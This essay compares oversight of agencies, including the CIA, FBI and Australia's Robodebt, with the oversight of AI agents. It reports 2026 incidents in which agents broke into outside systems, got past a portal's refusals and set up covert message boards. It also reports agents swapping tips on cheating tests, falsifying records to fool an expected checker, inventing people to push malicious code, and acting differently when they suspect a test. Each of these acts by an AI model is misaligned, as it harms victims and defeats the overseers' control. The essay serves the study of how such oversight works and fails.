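Moe also doubted that Congress's powers over agencies are as strong as the theory assumes. The president chooses an agency's leaders, and Congress usually accepts the choice. New legislation is hard to pass. Congress can cut an agency's budget, but cutting the budget of an agency that enforces the law too little will make it enforce the law even less. Moe therefore thought that Weingast and Moran had shown how Congress might control an agency but had given no reason to expect that it does.

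The curbs of 1980 are hard for both sides to explain. Congress did pass a statute, after hearings and a lapse in funding, so its powers over the commission were real. But a commission that anticipated its overseers' wishes would have dropped the proposal before they had to act. The think tank AIER compares Congress's power to rewrite an agency's statute to nuclear weapons, because the power restrains agencies merely by existing, but concedes that Congress had to use it on this one. Weingast and Moran blame the backlog of old proceedings and perhaps a stubborn chairman.

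The charge that the commission exceeded its mandate is weak if the statute defines the mandate. "Unfair" is a broad word, Congress had confirmed the commission's rulemaking power only three years before the proposal, and no court had held the proposal unlawful when Congress stopped it. The charge is stronger if the mandate is what most of Congress wanted, because the subcommittee that the commission seemed to follow had been well to the left of the Senate as a whole for most of the decade before 1977.

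### Intelligence agencies before 1975

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), denied it police powers and any role in internal security. Yet from 1953 to 1973 the CIA opened mail passing through New York between Americans and the Soviet Union. It resealed the letters, and people had no way of knowing they had been opened. From 1967 it also kept files on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had domestic duties, but from 1956 to 1971 it also ran a secret programme to disrupt political groups it considered dangerous. The FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as suggesting he kill himself.

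People who suspected surveillance found it hard to challenge. In 1970 a former Army captain, Christopher Pyle, revealed that the Army was watching civilian political groups, and some of the people affected sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in 1972 because they could not show that the programme's existence had harmed them.

Legislators could have inspected the agencies, but few wanted to. The conference paper *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004) uses the private papers of dead legislators to compare Congress's oversight of the CIA in 1950, 1955 and 1958. Oversight was by far the most vigorous in 1958, but it was never systematic. In 1956 the Senate voted 59 to 27 against creating a joint committee to supervise the agency. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on the committees that oversaw the CIA at the time, explained that its officials were willing to talk, but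 there were things he would rather not know.

The first effective alarms came from people who broke the law or leaked secrets. In March 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. The FBI ended its disruption programme the next month. In 1973 the CIA's director ordered his staff to report anything that might have violated the agency's charter, and their answers filled nearly 700 pages. William Colby, who soon succeeded him, described the answers to the senior legislators who oversaw the agency, and they kept the information quiet. The *New York Times* published much of the story in December 1974. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho.

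The Church Committee interviewed about 800 people and found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. Congress had never inspected these agencies on such a scale. By the time the committee reported in 1976, the agencies had already stopped most of the programmes it described. The CIA had opened mail for 20 years, and the FBI had run its disruption programme for 15 years.

The committee had more effect on how Congress later supervised the agencies. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created one in 1977. Each had some authority over the agencies' budgets and staff who could read secret documents. A 1978 law generally required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep both committees fully informed. These changes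 gave Congress regular police-patrol oversight in a field where outsiders could rarely raise an alarm.

The new committees still depended heavily on what officials chose to tell them. In 1986 they learned from a Lebanese magazine that the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Some of the proceeds had gone to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had forbidden the administration to arm. After 2001 the CIA held and tortured suspects in secret prisons, and most members of the two committees knew nothing about its interrogation methods until 2006.

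In another case the committees knew what an agency was doing and let it continue. From 2006 the National Security Agency relied on a clause about business records to collect details of most Americans' telephone calls. Two senators on the intelligence committee warned in 2011 that the public would be shocked by how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules prevented them from saying more. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. Two years later an appeals court held that the clause had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it within a month.

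This comes closer to mandate creep than anything in the Federal Trade Commission's case. Police-patrol oversight did not stop it because the legislators who inspected the programme accepted the agency's view of its own powers. Affected parties would have challenged that view in court much earlier if they had known about it.

### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people and continued for years, although many of them complained. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated why it continued. Most of the dates and figures that follow come from the overview of the commission's report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

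The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits and recovered overpayments. By law, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight. The department checked people's declared incomes against the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. Each year, staff used to take the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files and ask the recipient, and if necessary the employer, to explain the difference.

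In its May 2015 budget the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 such differences from three financial years. Staff had handled 20,000 a year, and at that rate the work would have taken 43 years. From September 2016 an automated system sent out 20,000 notices a week.

If the recipient did not explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. For example, a student might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, then stop work and properly claim benefits for the second half. If the employer had reported the job as lasting all year, averaging would give $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system would then treat the student as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and raise a debt. Even recipients who replied could have their income averaged this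 way, because the letter invited them to confirm the yearly total without warning them how the system would use it.

The department had in effect reversed the burden of proof without asking Parliament. Legislatures sometimes do this deliberately, as Congress did for new drugs. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The letters also omitted the telephone number of the division responsible, because the department wanted people to reply online.

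Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, were the first to see the problem. In late 2014, before the scheme existed, they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department that ran the payments then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal and told Cabinet that the way it assessed income would not change. A summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes another early warning. In 2014 officials compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed.

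The error rate was so high that a very small patrol would have been enough to detect the problem. An inspector who recalculated two debts chosen at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that was wrong. Officials had in effect made this check themselves, but nobody outside the department had a reason to look at the result.

Complaints began soon after the system reached full speed. In December 2016 and January 2017 the news carried many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced errors. By the end of January the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Ministers replied that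 nothing had changed and attacked the critics in the media.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes the experience of Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal and gave his first ruling on Robodebt in March 2017. He and other members set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department did not appeal, but recalculated the debts of successful appellants and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients seldom learned of them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

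Losing appeals did little to deter the department because it could still collect the debts that no one had appealed. If it raised 100 unlawful debts of $2,000 each, then lost ten appeals and cancelled those debts, it could still collect $180,000 from the other 90 people. Tribunal rulings would have changed its behaviour only if it had applied them to people who had not appealed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the robodebt scheme in early 2017. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the department withheld documents that raised doubts about the scheme's legality. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, still had doubts and raised them in a draft of his report, but the final version left them out. When his office pressed for the 2014 legal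 advice, the Department of Social Services provided it with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised many technical faults in the robodebt system but concluded that the debts it raised were accurate, given the information available. His office had examined the system's rules and accepted that they reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited the report whenever anyone, including a Senate committee, criticised the scheme. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good".

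In August 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Officials never had the opinion finalised, and nobody acted on it.

Two cases in the Federal Court ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free lawyers, applied for judicial review in February 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a former student with a debt of over $3,700. According to PPESydney, the department reduced the debt to about $600 within a week and to zero at the first hearing, so the court never ruled on averaging. The department had also taken the tax refund of Deanna Amato, another former student, to pay a debt of just over $3,200. After she sued, the department recalculated her debt as $1.48.

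The government could not keep settling such cases without finding out whether it would lose one. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, said that averaging could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. On 27 November, with both sides' consent, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish that Amato owed a debt (order quoted in barnoldlaw, 2021). The declaration came five years after the first legal advice and nearly three years after the first wave of complaints.

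The Australian government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people affected by the Robodebt scheme, or nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in 2020, but evidence from the Royal Commission led to an appeal, and in September 2025 the government offered a further $475 million. The Federal Court called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" in its 2026 judgment on the new settlement. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

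The complaints were numerous, mostly true and specific enough to identify the fault, so they met most of the conditions for a useful fire alarm. They failed because the people who received them did not want to act on them. Ministers had promised large savings, and officials knew it. The department could also prevent a binding decision by cancelling the complainant's debt when a case got close to one. Because the computer repeated the error in every case, complainants needed a remedy that covered every case, and only a court or the government could provide one.

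The Royal Commission's recommendations address some of these weaknesses. They include publishing the tribunal's important first-level welfare decisions, legally requiring agencies to help the Ombudsman, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Such audits could have found the errors without waiting for recipients to prove them, but they would not have helped if the auditors had accepted the department's reading of the law, as the Ombudsman did.

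### What follows from three scandals

A well-documented case can show how a method of control fails. The Masterton file is good evidence that an agency can concede individual complaints to keep a policy going, because the dates and the lawyers' advice are on record. One such case is enough to refute the idea that enough true complaints will always correct an agency. Comparing events within a case also helps to identify a cause. Robodebt continued despite intense publicity in early 2017 and ended two months after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. However, by 2019 the government also knew that the scheme would never save as much as promised, which must have made it easier to give up.

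We can't tell from these histories how often complaints or inspections fail, because all three are famous for what went wrong. Suppose agencies exceed their powers 100 times, and complaints correct 80 of these cases within a month, five become national scandals and 15 never come to light. Someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that complaints hardly ever work, when they worked 80% of the time. That person would also miss the 15 hidden cases, in which every method failed. Secret agencies probably account for more than their share of hidden cases, and much of what the Church Committee examined might have stayed hidden without a burglary and several leaks.

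## How problems with AI systems in use have come to light

The CIA was able to open mail for 20 years partly because hardly anyone outside the agency could see it happening. Breaches by an AI system ought to be easier to find, since its operator can record almost everything it does. AI agents are programs built on language models that work through long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. In a series of incidents in 2026, agents entered computer systems, used websites or contacted people without permission. These incidents show how often somebody looked at the records in time.

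None of these systems was an AI enforcer, meaning an AI system with authority to detect breaches of a set of rules and act on them. Most were in training or being tested, without the full set of safeguards that companies put on their public products. A real enforcement agency did use the Robodebt software, but that software only applied a fixed formula. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how an AI enforcer would treat its mandate, but better evidence of how long people can take to notice that an AI system has gone beyond its instructions.

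### Who noticed, and how soon

Models from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident during one of its tests.

| What happened | When it began | Who noticed first | Delay | First public account |
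|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | About three months | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board inside the company's systems | 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May | About two weeks | OpenAI, August |
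| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | First half of 2026 | The wiki's moderators, by June | Up to about two months | Reuters, by early September |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to eight weeks | Australia's prime minister, September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Five days at most | Hugging Face, 16 July |
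| Agents in an AISI test targeted real people and organisations | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | Three days | AISI, 4 August |

Hugging Face detected the attack with monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used a model they could run on their own computers.

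Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a security alert on 19 July prompted the company to investigate, and that it connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they no longer worked. Fire-alarm oversight usually assumes that victims know whom to complain about, but Hugging Face could not have told a regulator which company to question until OpenAI came forward.

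*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report by independent researchers called the Nightingale collective, who counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents to a largely dormant programming wiki. The agents exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, and about half the accounts had names that referred to the company. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent directed the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

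An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, without the government noticing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent several times before it found another way in, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Such refusals could have served as a warning. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

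A disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations for incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, four of them involving the same victim. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had noticed anything. In the same episode, a public software library automatically removed a malicious package that one model had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and 15 real systems had run the package by then.

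AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

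The account of Google's incident is much thinner. bzh.life says only that Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a security test in May.

### Records that nobody was reading

Anthropic found its earliest incident about three months after it happened, but only two days after the company started looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

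Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. It would have needed to check about 15,000 for a 50% chance. AISI's problem was much more common, and a random sample of ten of its 122 runs would have had a 59% chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones. Even a check that found a bad run could only have limited the damage, because it would have come after the event.

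Unlike Congress, which could never read every file in an agency, an AI company can have software read every record, but doing so is expensive. The week before the Australian inquiry's hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, Information Age reports.

OpenAI's staff also saw signs of trouble without recognising what they meant. In late May, a team noticed that agents were using the internal message board and had reached the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. Security staff wiped the board while repairing the system, but their leaders did not know what it had been for. OpenAI restarted its tests, the agents rebuilt the board by 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*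 (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers wrongly marked some of the warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. An overseer who receives many false complaints may also dismiss a true one.

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October, but its review went back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The table also makes companies that search their records look worse than those that do not, because a company that reports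 no incidents may have had none or may never have looked.

### When the system knows about the inspection

Inspectors have to rely on records that an AI agent may be able to alter. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had falsified some of the entries in small experiments that were easy to spot. METR saw no sign of more ambitious tampering, but pointed out that successful tampering might leave no trace.

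The agents did this because they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up that check. On Java, village officials who expected an audit stole less, whereas many of OpenAI's agents responded to an expected check by looking for ways to hide what they had done. These agents also had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. The prospect of inspection may work better when the agent has an honest way to pass.

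The three researchers had about 1,300 records to study, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often took a charitable view of the conduct they were reviewing. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

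Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two models not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the reasoning that the trained models wrote before acting also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced rule-breaking, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would remain outside tests.

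Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and breaks its rules in 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other tasks. Inspectors will measure a rate of 2.8%, but the true rate in use will be 10% if the model never mistakes real work for a test.

In Anthropic's incidents, the same kind of reasoning seems to have made the models behave worse. The company had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer one stopped. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks it is in a test of honesty, and worse if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, so inspectors cannot correct for this by always adjusting their results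 in the same direction. AISI has not yet established when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Inspectors can try to detect such beliefs by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI had software that did this, but was not running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack and knew what to look for.

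The method may also be losing its value. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, so it is relying more heavily on a method that is becoming less informative.

### Inspectors who need the company's permission

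METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but it worked on terms the company set. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It invited the researchers for two days and then twice more, for six days in all. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

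METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR want to stay in a company's good graces because their access is entirely at its discretion. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to please the factories that hired them. Unlike them, METR published the terms of its investigation, so readers can judge how much it could have found.

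METR has since said that, for a thorough inquiry, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic and AISI both plan to have METR review their incidents.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see problems as they develop instead of reconstructing them afterwards. However, a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably ask them to leave.

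Legal powers avoid that weakness. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The Gujarat trial suggests that how well audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone rechecks a sample of their work.

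### Duties to report, and employees who speak up

When victims do not know what happened to them or who did it, the developer may be the only one able to report it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when.

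American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mainly by death, injury or the risk of a catastrophe. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. A letter from individual members has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

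Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. A 15-day reporting limit would have brought the warning forward by about two weeks. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before 12 August, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

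Employees can raise an alarm when their company will not. Unnamed OpenAI staff told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. California's law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. An employee worried about agents cheating on a wiki might have found it hard to show either. The European Union's general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, which should help staff who know that their employer has missed a reporting deadline.

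### What public bodies do with a warning

OpenAI emailed its warning about the Medicare portal to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, kept for security tips from the public. According to documents that the government released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, staff first saw the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

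Officials spent part of that time checking whether the warning was true, as they should, but they were also thinking about publicity. The agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment and an agency that has failed to notice a break-in share an interest in keeping the break-in quiet.

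Public bodies may find it just as hard to supervise their own AI agents. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials said oversight started with an event, such as a new project or the use of a new kind of data. Once the data protection or security unit had approved a system, the agencies generally did not treat supervision as a continuing job. Only one official worked in an organisation with a dedicated AI oversight body that had formal authority.

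Officials often had adversarial relations with the units that approved their projects. Some said they cut back a project before showing it to those units, much as a regulator might avoid decisions that provoke complaints. Projects went better when data protection or security specialists joined the team from the start. Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving much of the supervision to the departments that use the AI agents. They would keep some central oversight because those departments may come to depend on the technology they are supposed to check.

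Six interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are, and all the officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. They probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues, so other agencies may be less prepared. Approval at the start of a project would not have caught any of the 2026 incidents, because each began after someone had decided to let the agents run.

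## Which methods could work on an AI enforcer faster than its overseers

Suppose a legislature lets an AI system enforce the sales tax. The system reads businesses' returns and bank records, corrects mistakes, issues fines and, in serious cases, freezes accounts. It makes a million decisions a day. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take nearly 24,000 full-time staff, so people will check only a small fraction.

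The statute covers only sales tax, but in the bank records the system will also find unpaid wages, undeclared rent and much else that looks like wrongdoing. Fining people for these would be mandate creep, and it could happen even if the system had no wish for power. If developers trained the system to recover as much money as possible, it might find more to recover from violations just outside the statute than from unpaid sales tax.

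The example is invented, and conclusions about it rely largely on analogies with officials, factories and AI systems that do other work.

### Whether a theory of human agents fits

Economists built the theory of principals and agents around people, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that it suits AI systems too. They compare an employment contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. Nobody can write either one to cover every situation. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

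Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that human agents have interests of their own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle its goal should match the designer's. But if the reward differs from what the designer meant, the system can score well on it while acting against the designer's interests, which is the same conflict that arises with human agents.

A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair tempts them to invent faults, because repairs are easy to count and honest diagnosis is hard to measure. If developers reward an AI enforcer for recovering money, it may likewise neglect the limits of its mandate. Economists sometimes recommend weakening the reward for the measurable task, even when that reward could be made more precise.

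Later papers also make this comparison. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly specified objective as what economists and lawyers call a principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) claims that new terms for AI systems' covert pursuit of their own goals describe behaviour economists already defined.

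Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, check six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory against AI in public administration and conclude that the theory applies. Some assumptions fit easily, since an AI system's actions affect the government and officials cannot fully observe how it arrives at them. Others have to be adapted. The theory assumes a self-interested agent, which the paper replaces with a system whose outputs diverge from the principal's goals because of biased data or poor objectives. The theory also assumes that the principal dictates terms, but governments often have to accept what a vendor offers.

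The doubts mostly concern the remedies. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the familiar problems of hidden information and loyalty in AI agents but thinks incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not solve them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that agents built on language models lack some features of a normal agent. They cannot consent to the relationship, and their behaviour may change when somebody rewords an instruction. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, similarly asks whether theories of crime made for humans can explain what AI agents do to one another.

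In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used the theory to argue that people worry too much about automated systems escaping human control. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had imagined such failures. In one of Christiano's examples, "a law enforcement system may abruptly start seizing resources" and resist being switched off. Hanson argued that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency failures. A critic responded in *and the ai would have got away with it too if* that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions will be able to detect and punish abuses by AI systems.

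The theory describes the problem well, because an overseer who cannot read a million decisions has the same difficulty whether an official or a computer made them. Whether the methods of control carry over to an AI needs checking for each one. Procedures and inspections could work however the agent works internally, because they act on its decisions. Penalties are the hardest to carry over because they depend on the agent's motives.

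### Procedures set in advance

A statute could list what the tax enforcer may do freely, such as correcting the arithmetic on a return, and require it to prove its authority before doing anything else. Kolt describes a similar rule under which a commercial AI agent would be presumed disloyal until it explained how its actions served the user.

Ordinary software or a person would have to decide which actions fall outside the list, because an enforcer that sorted its own decisions could classify almost anything as routine. Somebody would also need time to judge the proof. If 2% of decisions fell outside the list, there would be 20,000 to judge each day, which would take about 480 people at ten minutes per decision.

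The statute should also require proof that the enforcer cannot write itself, in the form of outside records such as a bank's confirmation that an account belongs to the business. An official who has to justify a doubtful case at length may drop it to avoid the work, but a language model can produce a persuasive justification in seconds.

An enforcer could also refer doubtful cases to people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might show how well its goals match ours, since a badly aligned system loses more when people overrule it. But they warn that such a system could ask often about harmless matters and act alone where it expected people to object. Overseers would miss this if they only counted referrals.

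Notice and delay matter most before an action that nobody can undo. In the tax example, the office can refund a wrongful fine, but freezing a shop's account may put it out of business for good. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a human reviewer has no meaningful control if the review comes after the consequential change or relies on the wrong evidence. The reviewer needs an independent basis for judgment and the power to stop the action.

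Suppose the enforcer plans to freeze 100 accounts, 90 belonging to fraudsters and ten to honest shops. Ten days' notice lets 30 of the fraudsters move an average of $20,000 each, which costs the public $600,000. If a wrongful freeze would cost each shop $100,000 and all ten owners object in time, notice prevents $1 million in losses. If only five do, it prevents $500,000, which is less than the public loses. The Robodebt letters also gave notice, but they hid how the system would use the reply. Notice is useful only if people can understand it and reach somebody with the power to stop the action.

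Under a permanent mandate, one veto holder who likes an enforcer's overreach can block any correction. If the mandate instead expired every three years, that veto holder would need everyone else's consent to renew it.

The argument for an expiry date follows from the theory of legislatures rather than from any test on AI systems, and it assumes that legislators would be willing to let the mandate lapse. Wuttke and colleagues expect governments that replace staff with AI to lose the expertise needed to take the work back. An expiry date is therefore credible only while enough people can still do the job. If the tax office has dismissed its inspectors, letting the mandate expire means not collecting the tax, and everyone knows the legislature will renew it.

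### A review process that insiders can learn

Careful procedures can also help someone who later wants to abuse them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that builds review procedures around its AI systems and then hands them to a successor with different aims.

AI systems produce uncertain assessments, but an agency must decide whether to act. Officials therefore add a layer of thresholds, rules and records that either passes a proposed action or flags it for delay, revision or blocking. Because the law leaves many cases open, some actions will pass even though their legality is disputed. Peterson calls the practical boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface".

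The model has three stages. First, statutes and long-term investment set the safeguards. Then institutions under pressure to modernise choose how much official activity to send through AI-assisted review (scale) and how far to standardise that review (codification). Larger scale requires more codification because there are too few staff to judge every uncertain case individually. Finally, a democratic or autocratic successor takes over.

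An autocratic successor can break the rules openly, though records and clear standards make this harder. The successor can also submit a doubtful action, revise it if the review flags it, and try again. Peterson calls success by this route "within-form" erosion because every step passes the official procedure.

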